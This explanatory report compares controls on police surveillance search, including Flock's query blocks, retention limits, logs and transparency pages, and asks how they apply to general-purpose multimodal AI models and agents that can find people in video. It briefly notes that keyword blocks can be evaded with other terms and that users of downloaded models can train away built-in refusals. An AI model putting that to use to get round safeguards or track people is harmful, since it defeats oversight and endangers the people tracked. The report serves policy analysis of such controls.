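Even when a block works, it only stops certain words, so an officer can search for the same people using other terms. The officer could type "headscarf" in place of a religion, unless Flock blocks that word too, or describe hair instead of naming a race.

Leaving a function out of a product is a more reliable limit. Thomas says that Flock's plate readers never allow searches for people, which require one of its video cameras. A city that has only plate readers therefore can't search for a pedestrian in a red jacket. This protection depends on the company's product decisions, and BriefCam's French customers found that an update can add a function they hadn't ordered.

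On-screen warnings are the weakest of these controls. Before using the software, officers see a notice that Flock records their searches and that they are responsible for them. Nobody has published figures on whether the notice deters anyone. Langley has said of the whole system that officers should know they "will be held accountable", but many of the officers in the Post's cases evidently didn't expect to be.

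### Keeping less and sharing less

Until August 2026, Flock deleted plate data after 30 days unless a customer or a law set another period. The default is now seven days. Langley says that of the searches police run without a full plate number, over 90% happen within a week, which suggests that police would lose little from the change. At the rate Norfolk's cameras photographed Lee Schmidt's car, a search would find about 25 pictures from seven days instead of about 105 from 30 days.

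Existing customers keep their current retention periods unless they choose to change them, so the new default will at first affect few of the cameras already in place. It also covers only plate data, and Langley's announcement sets no limit for the video in which police search for people. Departments that accept the seven-day default can preserve data for an active investigation in what Flock calls Evidence Mode. The ACLU, which recommends 48 hours, says this could be an improvement if police save only the sightings that matter to a case. If they can save everything a search returns, they will also keep records of drivers nobody suspects.

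A shorter retention period would not have helped Bakely much. Her ex-boyfriend sometimes wrote to her within minutes of a trip, and he searched so often that seven days of data would have been enough. A shorter period better protects people from an officer who becomes interested in them weeks after a trip.

Limits on sharing reduce the number of officers who can search a city's cameras. In Mountain View, California, officials discovered that more than 250 outside agencies had run an estimated 600,000 searches of the city's data without permission, according to Gadget Review's *Police License Plate Searches Leak Into Public Search Results*. Turning sharing off completely is a clear rule that software can enforce, if the setting works. Flock's newer option lets a city accept searches for some purposes, such as finding stolen cars, and refuse others, such as immigration enforcement. But this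 again depends on the officer in the other city, who chooses which offence to enter.

### What the public can see

More than 1,500 agencies have published a Flock transparency page, which gives their policy, retention period, sharing partners and search activity. The logs on these pages replace the officer's name with a random code and omit the plate and any search terms, according to Have I Been Flocked's *The Memory Hole*. A resident can see that someone ran a search at 2 a.m. but can't tell whether the same officer is looking for the same car every night.

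Public-records requests have produced fuller logs, but these carry their own risks. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that some departments failed to remove licence plates, revealing active investigations and millions of people whom police had looked up. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* says that one Houston entry, containing a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history, went to more than 3,000 agencies. Such logs could help a suspect learn that police were looking for them, or a stalker find out whether a victim had gone to the police.

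Flock responded by threatening the website and limiting what records requests return. Van Pelt writes in *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* that the company also removed searchers' names from the logs that other agencies see. The leaks gave Flock good reason to hide plates from the general public, but hiding an officer's identity from the police department whose cameras that officer searched is harder to justify. Hiding plates can also make misuse harder to detect, since the victims in Milwaukee found the searches through the plates in the published log. A better arrangement would let drivers prove they own a car and then see past searches for it, with a delay for open investigations.

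Flock's own staff can be hard to identify too. Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* counted 606 searches of Dunwoody's cameras in five months by an account linked to the company, whose user's name was blacked out. Many of the searches were for political expression. Thomas's explanation that employees were testing the blocks with the city's permission may well account for them, but an outsider can't confirm that from a log with no names. After complaints that an employee had viewed a camera at a Jewish community centre during a demonstration, Flock said it would train staff to use more public places, such as shopping car parks.

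### Penalties and cancelled contracts

Some officers have faced serious consequences. A California jury convicted a former deputy of stalking his former fiancée, partly by using Flock, and he received six years in prison. The Orange City officer got five years of probation and a $618 fine. In Idaho, a sheriff who had searched for his wife's car several times a day resigned without facing charges. The attorney general said that misusing a plate reader was not in itself a crime there, though at least eight states have made such misuse a crime.

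Outside pressure matters even with the new tools. In October, the Washington Post said its reporting had led to two officers being disciplined whose departments had not done basic oversight, according to Newsroom America's *Washington Post Investigation Finds Police Misuse of Flock License Plate Camera Network* (2026).

Cities can also drop the vendor. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) cites an activist group's count of more than 50 agencies or local governments that cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or switched off their cameras between January and mid-August 2026. Not all did so because of misuse by officers, since many residents also objected to immigration searches. Dunwoody renewed its contract despite the complaints.

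These losses probably did more than the logs to change Flock's rules. In 2025 Langley said it wasn't the company's job to "police the police". He announced the compulsory controls 11 days after the Post published its investigation, though he says they came from years of work. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice calls them "window dressing", because officers still decide whom to search for without asking a judge. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who advises agencies and vendors, replies that officers often need plate data urgently and that a warrant could delay them.

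The new requirements also apply mainly to the police. In its summary for private customers, Flock Safety lists case numbers, compulsory misuse detection and automatic lockout as changes for law enforcement. A shop's security guard might not have to enter a case number to search for a former girlfriend by her coat, and only the guard's employer is likely to check the log.

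## Which of these controls work for general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI models can already help to find a person in surveillance video, although nobody built them for that job. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many tasks that their developers didn't specifically design them for, and *multimodal* ones can also read pictures and video. Controls that apply to the footage or to the police are about as effective for these models as they were for BriefCam. Controls that rely on a vendor, a purchase or a fixed list of functions are less effective, and some stop working once somebody has downloaded the model.

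### What these models can do with video

*MMReID-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 multimodal models could match a picture of a person to the same person among four candidates. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly 92.3% of the time with ordinary pictures and 78.6% when people had changed clothes. It was right 96% of the time when given an artist's sketch and 82.2% when given a written description. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a Chinese model, scored 84.3% on ordinary pictures and 63.0% after a change of clothes. Anyone can download its *weights*, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Several of the other models did no better than guessing, but all 15 are now at least a year old.

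A real search has far more than four candidates. The 500 cameras in the imaginary city produce 2.4 million tracks a day. A general-purpose model that took one second to compare each track with the suspect would need 28 days to get through them, while an embedding search would take about a second. So it makes sense for ordinary software to draw up a shortlist and for the general-purpose model to check it.

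*VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) tested this on footage of 22 people from seven office cameras over seven months. Two specialist networks proposed their best matches. When they disagreed about the top match, the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-27B reranked their combined shortlist. The better specialist alone ranked the right person first in 51.4% of searches. Merging the two specialists' scores raised this to 55.0%, and using Qwen raised it to 64.4%. On one set of searches that spanned different days, the rate rose from 35.5% to 46.9%, so the top match was still wrong in more than half of those searches.

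Nobody had trained any part of this system on the office footage, and Qwen ran on two graphics processors. Li and Gong first had to train their smaller language model on pairs of pedestrians. The two tests used different footage, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly, but a police force may no longer need that training.

Models can also process long recordings. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the developers inserted one telling frame into a video and asked the model to find it. The model succeeded every time in videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% of the time in videos of about two hours. But an inserted frame is easier to spot than a pedestrian in a grey coat. The imaginary city also records 12,000 hours of video a day, equivalent to 6,000 two-hour videos.

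*ForeSea* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to detective work, with questions such as when the person in a photograph joined a fight. Its system combines off-the-shelf parts with a video model that analyzes the closest matches to answer the question. It answered 66.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and took 2.6 seconds. It was much worse at locating the evidence. The overlap between the time ranges it gave and the correct ones was only 13.6% of the total time covered by either. An investigator could therefore get the right answer with the wrong time stamp, and fail to find the moment on the recording.

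Combining several cameras is harder still. *CrossView* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about events that several cameras had filmed at once. On surveillance footage, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly answered 23.3% of the timing questions and 27.8% of the counting questions. The paper concludes that models lack a general ability to reason across cameras, but the scores are too erratic to settle that, since a much smaller downloadable model got 60.0% on the timing questions. GPT-5.2 also received only 16 frames from each camera, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

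#### What an agent adds

An *agent* is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses a tool to use and reads the result. The model doesn't have to recognise or track anyone itself. In *Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (2026), the user describes a target in ordinary words, and an agent directs separate programs that detect, track and match it across roadside cameras. The task is far from solved. On questions that real users wrote, existing single-camera trackers scored 15 to 18 out of 100, and a cross-camera method applied without adaptation scored almost zero.

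The agent matters more when it can also open other records. Suppose a camera shows a woman getting out of a car. An agent with access to a plate reader can look up the car, find the registered owner, and check whether that person called emergency services that evening. Flock's OS Investigate already joins records in this way. None of these steps requires better person search than a department has now, and together they can identify the woman even if every camera was too far away to show her face.

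### Why they are harder to control

BriefCam analysed video, and its developer could list what it did, but there is no such list for a general-purpose model. An officer may use the same subscription to write a report and to compare two suspects' coats, without anyone at the police force deciding to introduce person search.

A popular chatbot also has far more users than BriefCam. French inspectors could count 57 working BriefCam licences in two national forces. To find a police officer or a stalker among a chatbot's users, its developer has to pick that person's requests out of an enormous number of harmless ones about photographs.

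General-purpose AI can also gain abilities after release, even if its developers change nothing. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues got Qwen to judge who is who by writing a better prompt and connecting the model to two other programs. BriefCam's face recognition, by contrast, came in an unrequested update that could be dated.

Finally, some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model offline. The developer can't see what that person does with the model, close their account or withdraw the model. The user can also remove the developer's built-in refusals by training the model further.

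### Control by control

| Control | What made it work for video search | Does a general-purpose model meet that condition? |
|---|---|---|
| A law that must authorise the use | Courts looked at what software did with the video, not at its name | Yes |
| A judge's approval for each case | Police had to say whom they were looking for | Yes for a named target, no for an open-ended question |
| Impact assessment | The software had known functions | Only for one particular set-up |
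| Removal of a function | The function was a separate part | Not inside the model, but operators can limit its tools |
| Logs | Each search left an entry that outsiders could read | Only if the operator records the agent's own searches |
| Retention limits | Nobody can search deleted data | Yes, if the limit covers the model's notes |
| Blocked queries | The vendor ran the software | Yes on a hosted service, no after a download |
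| Purchasing rules | The police needed to buy something | Often not |
| Liability | The victim knew about the search and whom to sue | Less often |

Of these controls, the requirement that a law authorise the use carries over best to general-purpose AI. When the Conseil d'État ruled against Nice, it objected to systematic and automated analysis of street video without a legal basis. A town that used a chatbot for the same analysis would need the same basis, but its use would be harder to detect. Campaigners could take French towns to court over BriefCam because the software had a name and a distributor. If a municipal officer uploads clips to a general-purpose service, there is no special product for an inspector to look for.

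Requiring a judge's approval works if the request names a person, a place and a period, because the judge can refuse or narrow the request whatever software the police use. It doesn't suit a question like "who behaved suspiciously near the station last week?", where the police have no suspect until an AI agent picks one out. To keep the safeguard, the law has to require approval before the agent searches, not only before an officer follows up the result.

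The AI Act's future approval rule for searches of recordings covers only biometric identification, and a general-purpose model can compare two pictures without storing a template of anyone. The rule should probably still apply if the model compares people's faces or builds, because it is then using their bodies to single somebody out. A police force could reasonably expect its supplier to dispute this.

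An impact assessment of the model alone is nearly useless, because nobody can list everything the model might do. The assessment has to cover a particular installation: which cameras and databases the model can access, what officers may ask it, and how often it picks out the wrong person at that site. The police force would need to repeat the assessment after adding a database or changing the model. France's interior ministry did not complete even one assessment of BriefCam on time, so a rule requiring a new assessment after every change will need enforcement.

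#### What operators can still remove

BriefCam could sell a version without face recognition because face recognition was a separate component. A general-purpose model has no such component to remove. Its ability to tell two coats apart is part of its ability to describe a picture, so a developer can only train the model to refuse certain requests.

Operators can instead limit the model's access, so that it can't search the video index even if it would be good at doing so. A force could let its model read reports and policy documents but not camera footage, or let it search footage by place and time but not by appearance. Software enforces these limits without judging anyone's motives, but like Flock's product decisions, they last only until an administrator changes the setting.

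Query blocking could work better on a hosted AI service than it does now. Flock's filters match particular words, while a language model can recognise that a police search for "women in headscarves" selects people by religion. It can also wrongly refuse to help find a missing woman who was wearing a headscarf. If the police ran a downloaded model instead, they would write and enforce their own blocks.

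#### Keeping and recording less than it seems

A retention limit on video and its index works with any model, but a general-purpose model also creates new records. It might describe a clip as "man, about 40, red jacket, limping, with a boy", and that description may remain in a chat history or a database after the video is deleted.

Such notes take up little space. A program that starts a new 30-second clip every 25 seconds would produce 3,456 descriptions per camera per day. At two kilobytes per description, 500 cameras would produce about 104 gigabytes a month, not much more than the month's index of embeddings. A deletion rule that covers only video and biometric data would leave the notes in place.

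Logs need a similar extension. The Next Web points out that Flock designed its current safeguards around searches that a person starts. With an agent, an officer might type one question and the software might then run dozens of searches, including some for people the officer never mentioned. A supervisor needs a record of the officer's name, the question and every search, because the question alone would leave out most of what happened and the searches might be attributed only to "the agent".

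#### Buying and suing

American councils have a say when police want to buy surveillance equipment, and the French government influenced towns through camera grants. Neither purchase reviews nor grants give much control over a model that is free to download or that the city already pays for as an office assistant. San Francisco's ordinance is better suited to these models because it also covers new uses of existing technology, but it still relies on the police recognising that asking a chatbot about a video is a new use.

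People can sue over a search only if they know about it. Robert Williams could sue Detroit because he learned that face recognition had led to his arrest. A general-purpose model also makes it harder to decide who is to blame, because the developer may point to its terms of use, the company that connected the model may point to the police's instructions, and the police may say that an officer checked the result. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but usually would not cover a wrongful stop that causes no injury.

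### A police force connects a model to its cameras

The nearest published example is software that researchers developed with the police in Rochester, New York, to review body-camera footage. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is built on Gemma 4 12B, a downloadable model from Google. Before anybody asks a question, the model processes every recording in 30-second clips, producing a description of what can be seen and heard in each clip and a score for how unusual it is. An officer can then ask questions about the whole archive in ordinary language.

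The agent searches those notes for likely clips, but must rewatch a clip in light of the officer's question before citing it. The software deletes citations to any clip the agent hasn't rewatched. This is a useful safeguard against invented evidence, although the model can still misinterpret the footage.

OmniEye runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and needs no cloud service, because police are often not allowed to send such footage to an outside company. For a larger test, the researchers processed 993 recordings on two data-centre processors. The model marked 3.5% of the 17,096 clips as ones a reviewer must watch. Keita and colleagues built the system for training and review, including reviews of officer misconduct. It searches written descriptions and does not match people by embeddings, but a force that already has an appearance-search index could use that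 index to match people.

If the police in the imaginary city ran the model on all the video, and each clip took ten seconds, they would need 200 processors running day and night. It would be much cheaper to have the model search the existing index and process only the results.

An officer uploads the clip of the man who robbed the kiosk and asks where he went and whom he met. As in the earlier example, the index returns 16 true sightings and 240 false ones for the day. Suppose the model rejects nine out of ten false sightings and keeps nine out of ten true ones. The officer now gets about 14 true sightings and 24 false ones, so 37% of the hits are right instead of 6%. This is a big improvement, but most of the hits still show innocent people.

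To answer the second half of the question, the agent finds a woman who stood beside the man at a bus stop. It then searches for her too and uses a plate reader to find her name, without any officer having decided that she was worth following.

French law should stop the plan before the first search. Investigators may run software on recordings they have seized for a case, but no law clearly allows a permanent index of everyone on the street. San Francisco's police would have to submit a policy to the Board of Supervisors, but they could use the tool for up to a year first. A British force could go ahead under its general legal powers and its own policy. Virginia's limits would cover the search for the woman's car but probably not the searches for her on foot.

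In any country, how much harm the agent could do would depend on the force's own settings. The force could require a new case number and an officer's approval before the agent searches for a second person. OmniEye's log is a good starting point because it records the question, the clips the agent rewatched and a digital fingerprint of the answer, and makes later tampering detectable. But these entries name the agent as the actor, so the force would also have to record which officer asked the question. Someone other than that officer would have to read the log, as the case of the Georgia police chief showed.

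### What the developers forbid

The companies that run general-purpose models set their own rules for customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect in its current form on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
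|---|---|---|---|
| Following someone through recordings | Forbidden without consent, including through "analysis of previously collected data" | Forbids monitoring or profiling people's private information without authorisation | Forbids tracking or monitoring people without consent |
| Face recognition | Forbidden as a way to track people | Forbids face databases without consent and live biometric identification in public | Forbids using biometrics without legally required consent |
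| Police use | Forbids monitoring in investigations and suggesting whom to investigate | Needs OpenAI's review and approval | No separate rule |
| Building surveillance tools | Forbidden | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Exceptions | Contracts with certain government customers | Approved partners, case by case | Where public benefits substantially outweigh the harm |

The three companies' policies treat a search for the kiosk robber differently. Anthropic's standard policy forbids it because the man has not consented to it and the ban covers old recordings as well as live video. OpenAI's policy allows it only if the company has approved the police force's use. Google's policy bans tracking without consent, but the police could argue that catching a robber is a substantial public benefit.

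Anthropic's ban is the clearest of the three. It covers non-biometric searches, such as for a red jacket, as well as searches for a face. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the same principle to agents that follow people's movements. The ban also restricts legitimate police work the most, because the standard terms make no exception for a missing child or a serious crime. A police force that wanted an exception would have to negotiate a contract.

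All three companies can make exceptions that outsiders may never see, whereas a parliament that allows a new kind of search has to publish the law. OpenAI's policy lists live biometric identification among the things customers may "never" do, but also lets the company lift "certain restrictions" for specific partners, without specifying which ones.

### How they enforce their rules

Gizmodo, citing Semafor, reported in 2025 that some law-enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's rules. Biometric Update reported in 2024 that Microsoft had barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. Microsoft barred police elsewhere only from certain uses, such as live face recognition with body cameras.

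It is harder to tell how often the companies catch users who track people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure covers every kind of violation and doesn't show how many of the accounts were used to track people.

OpenAI's threat reports describe individual cases. In February 2025 the company banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to edit and debug code for a tool that monitored social media for protests against China. The users said the tool was for Chinese security services. That October OpenAI reported banning a user who had asked for help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs. The proposal involved no cameras, but it closely resembles the searches for suspicious journeys in Britain and Xinjiang.

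The bans ended these users' access to ChatGPT, but not necessarily to the tools. According to OpenAI, the social-media tool seemed to run at least partly on other companies' models, including a downloadable one from Meta. OpenAI could stop helping with the code and warn the public, which is worthwhile, but it could not switch the tool off.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a much larger customer, Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that intercepts communications. The Guardian had reported in August that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company said a review of its own business records had found evidence that supported parts of the report.

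This is good evidence that a supplier can act against a government. But Microsoft said that it had not looked at the customer's content, so it relied on journalists to learn what the unit was storing. Losing a supplier was a setback for the unit, but The Guardian reported that it had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the original article.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Defense Department challenged a developer's right to set such limits. Anthropic let the military use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The department demanded permission for every lawful use, and a $200 million contract collapsed, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026).

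The Pentagon had a serious argument. Congress and the courts decide what surveillance is legal in the United States, and voters can remove politicians who get it wrong, but not the managers of an AI company. A military that relies on a supplier's model also has reason to worry that the supplier might refuse a request in an emergency.

Anthropic argued that the law permits too much. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI can assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. The American rulings on cameras support this, since most judges have let police search plate-reader databases without a warrant. "Every lawful use" could therefore include much of what this reference calls mass surveillance.

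The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to cut ties with it, and told military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Anthropic sued, and on 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, ruled in its favour, calling the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

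Lin's final order permanently blocks those measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. So a developer may refuse to help with surveillance, and the government may hire another that will. Lin did not decide whether the surveillance would have been legal, and a trial court's decision doesn't bind other judges.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the department won't use OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. As written, these terms address much of what worried Amodei. But The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only parts of the contract, so the public had to trust the company and the government to keep their word. A retention limit in a city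 ordinance is easier to check, because the ordinance is public and an auditor can look for old data.

OpenAI says in its principles for national security work that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. To do that, those institutions need to know what the government is doing. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced training and tools for the public bodies that oversee such work. These could help an understaffed regulator, but the regulator would be learning from a company whose customers it has to supervise.

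### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The EU is the main place where developers of general-purpose models have legal duties. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the delay to the high-risk rules did not affect them, as the law firm Cooley explains. Developers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

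For person search, the Act's documentation requirement provides more information than protection. A police force could use the documentation to write its impact assessment. The documentation must include the developer's acceptable-use policy, but the Act doesn't require that policy to forbid surveillance. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from most of the paperwork, unless the model counts as a systemic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess, such as help with cyberattacks. Mass surveillance isn't one of them, although developers should also consider risks to fundamental rights.

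Article 25 of the Act is less noticed but matters more to the police. Under it, anyone who repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of its provider. A police force that turned a chatbot into a face-search tool for suspects would therefore have to test, document and register it. This addresses the complaint that nobody is responsible for a model with no fixed purpose. But the EU has postponed Article 25 to December 2027. National authorities, not the EU's AI Office, will mostly supervise police systems.

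### Regulating the use or the product

One view is that general-purpose AI changes little, because good laws already regulate what people do, not which tool they use. Following a woman across a city without a legal basis is just as unlawful with a chatbot as with BriefCam. JUSTICE took this approach when it asked for a British law based on what a tool does. Such a law doesn't become outdated when a new model is released.

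The opposing view is that rules on use have worked only when there was a product to inspect and an operator to question. Regulators learned what French police had been doing because BriefCam had licences, invoices and a distributor. Campaigners could study millions of American searches because thousands of departments used the same company's log. Flock changed the terms for every new customer when it shortened its default retention period. If each department connects its own downloaded model, there will be no common log to request or company to pressure.

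The first view is right about what the law should cover, and the second about how to find out when police break it. A model can run on any computer, but a month of video from hundreds of cameras is stored in only a few places, whose owners are usually known. Lawmakers could therefore put the duties on those owners. The owner of a video index can give each connected program its own key, tie every request to a named officer and refuse programs that have no assessment. An auditor could then ask the owner which programs had read the index, even if the police had never bought any of them.
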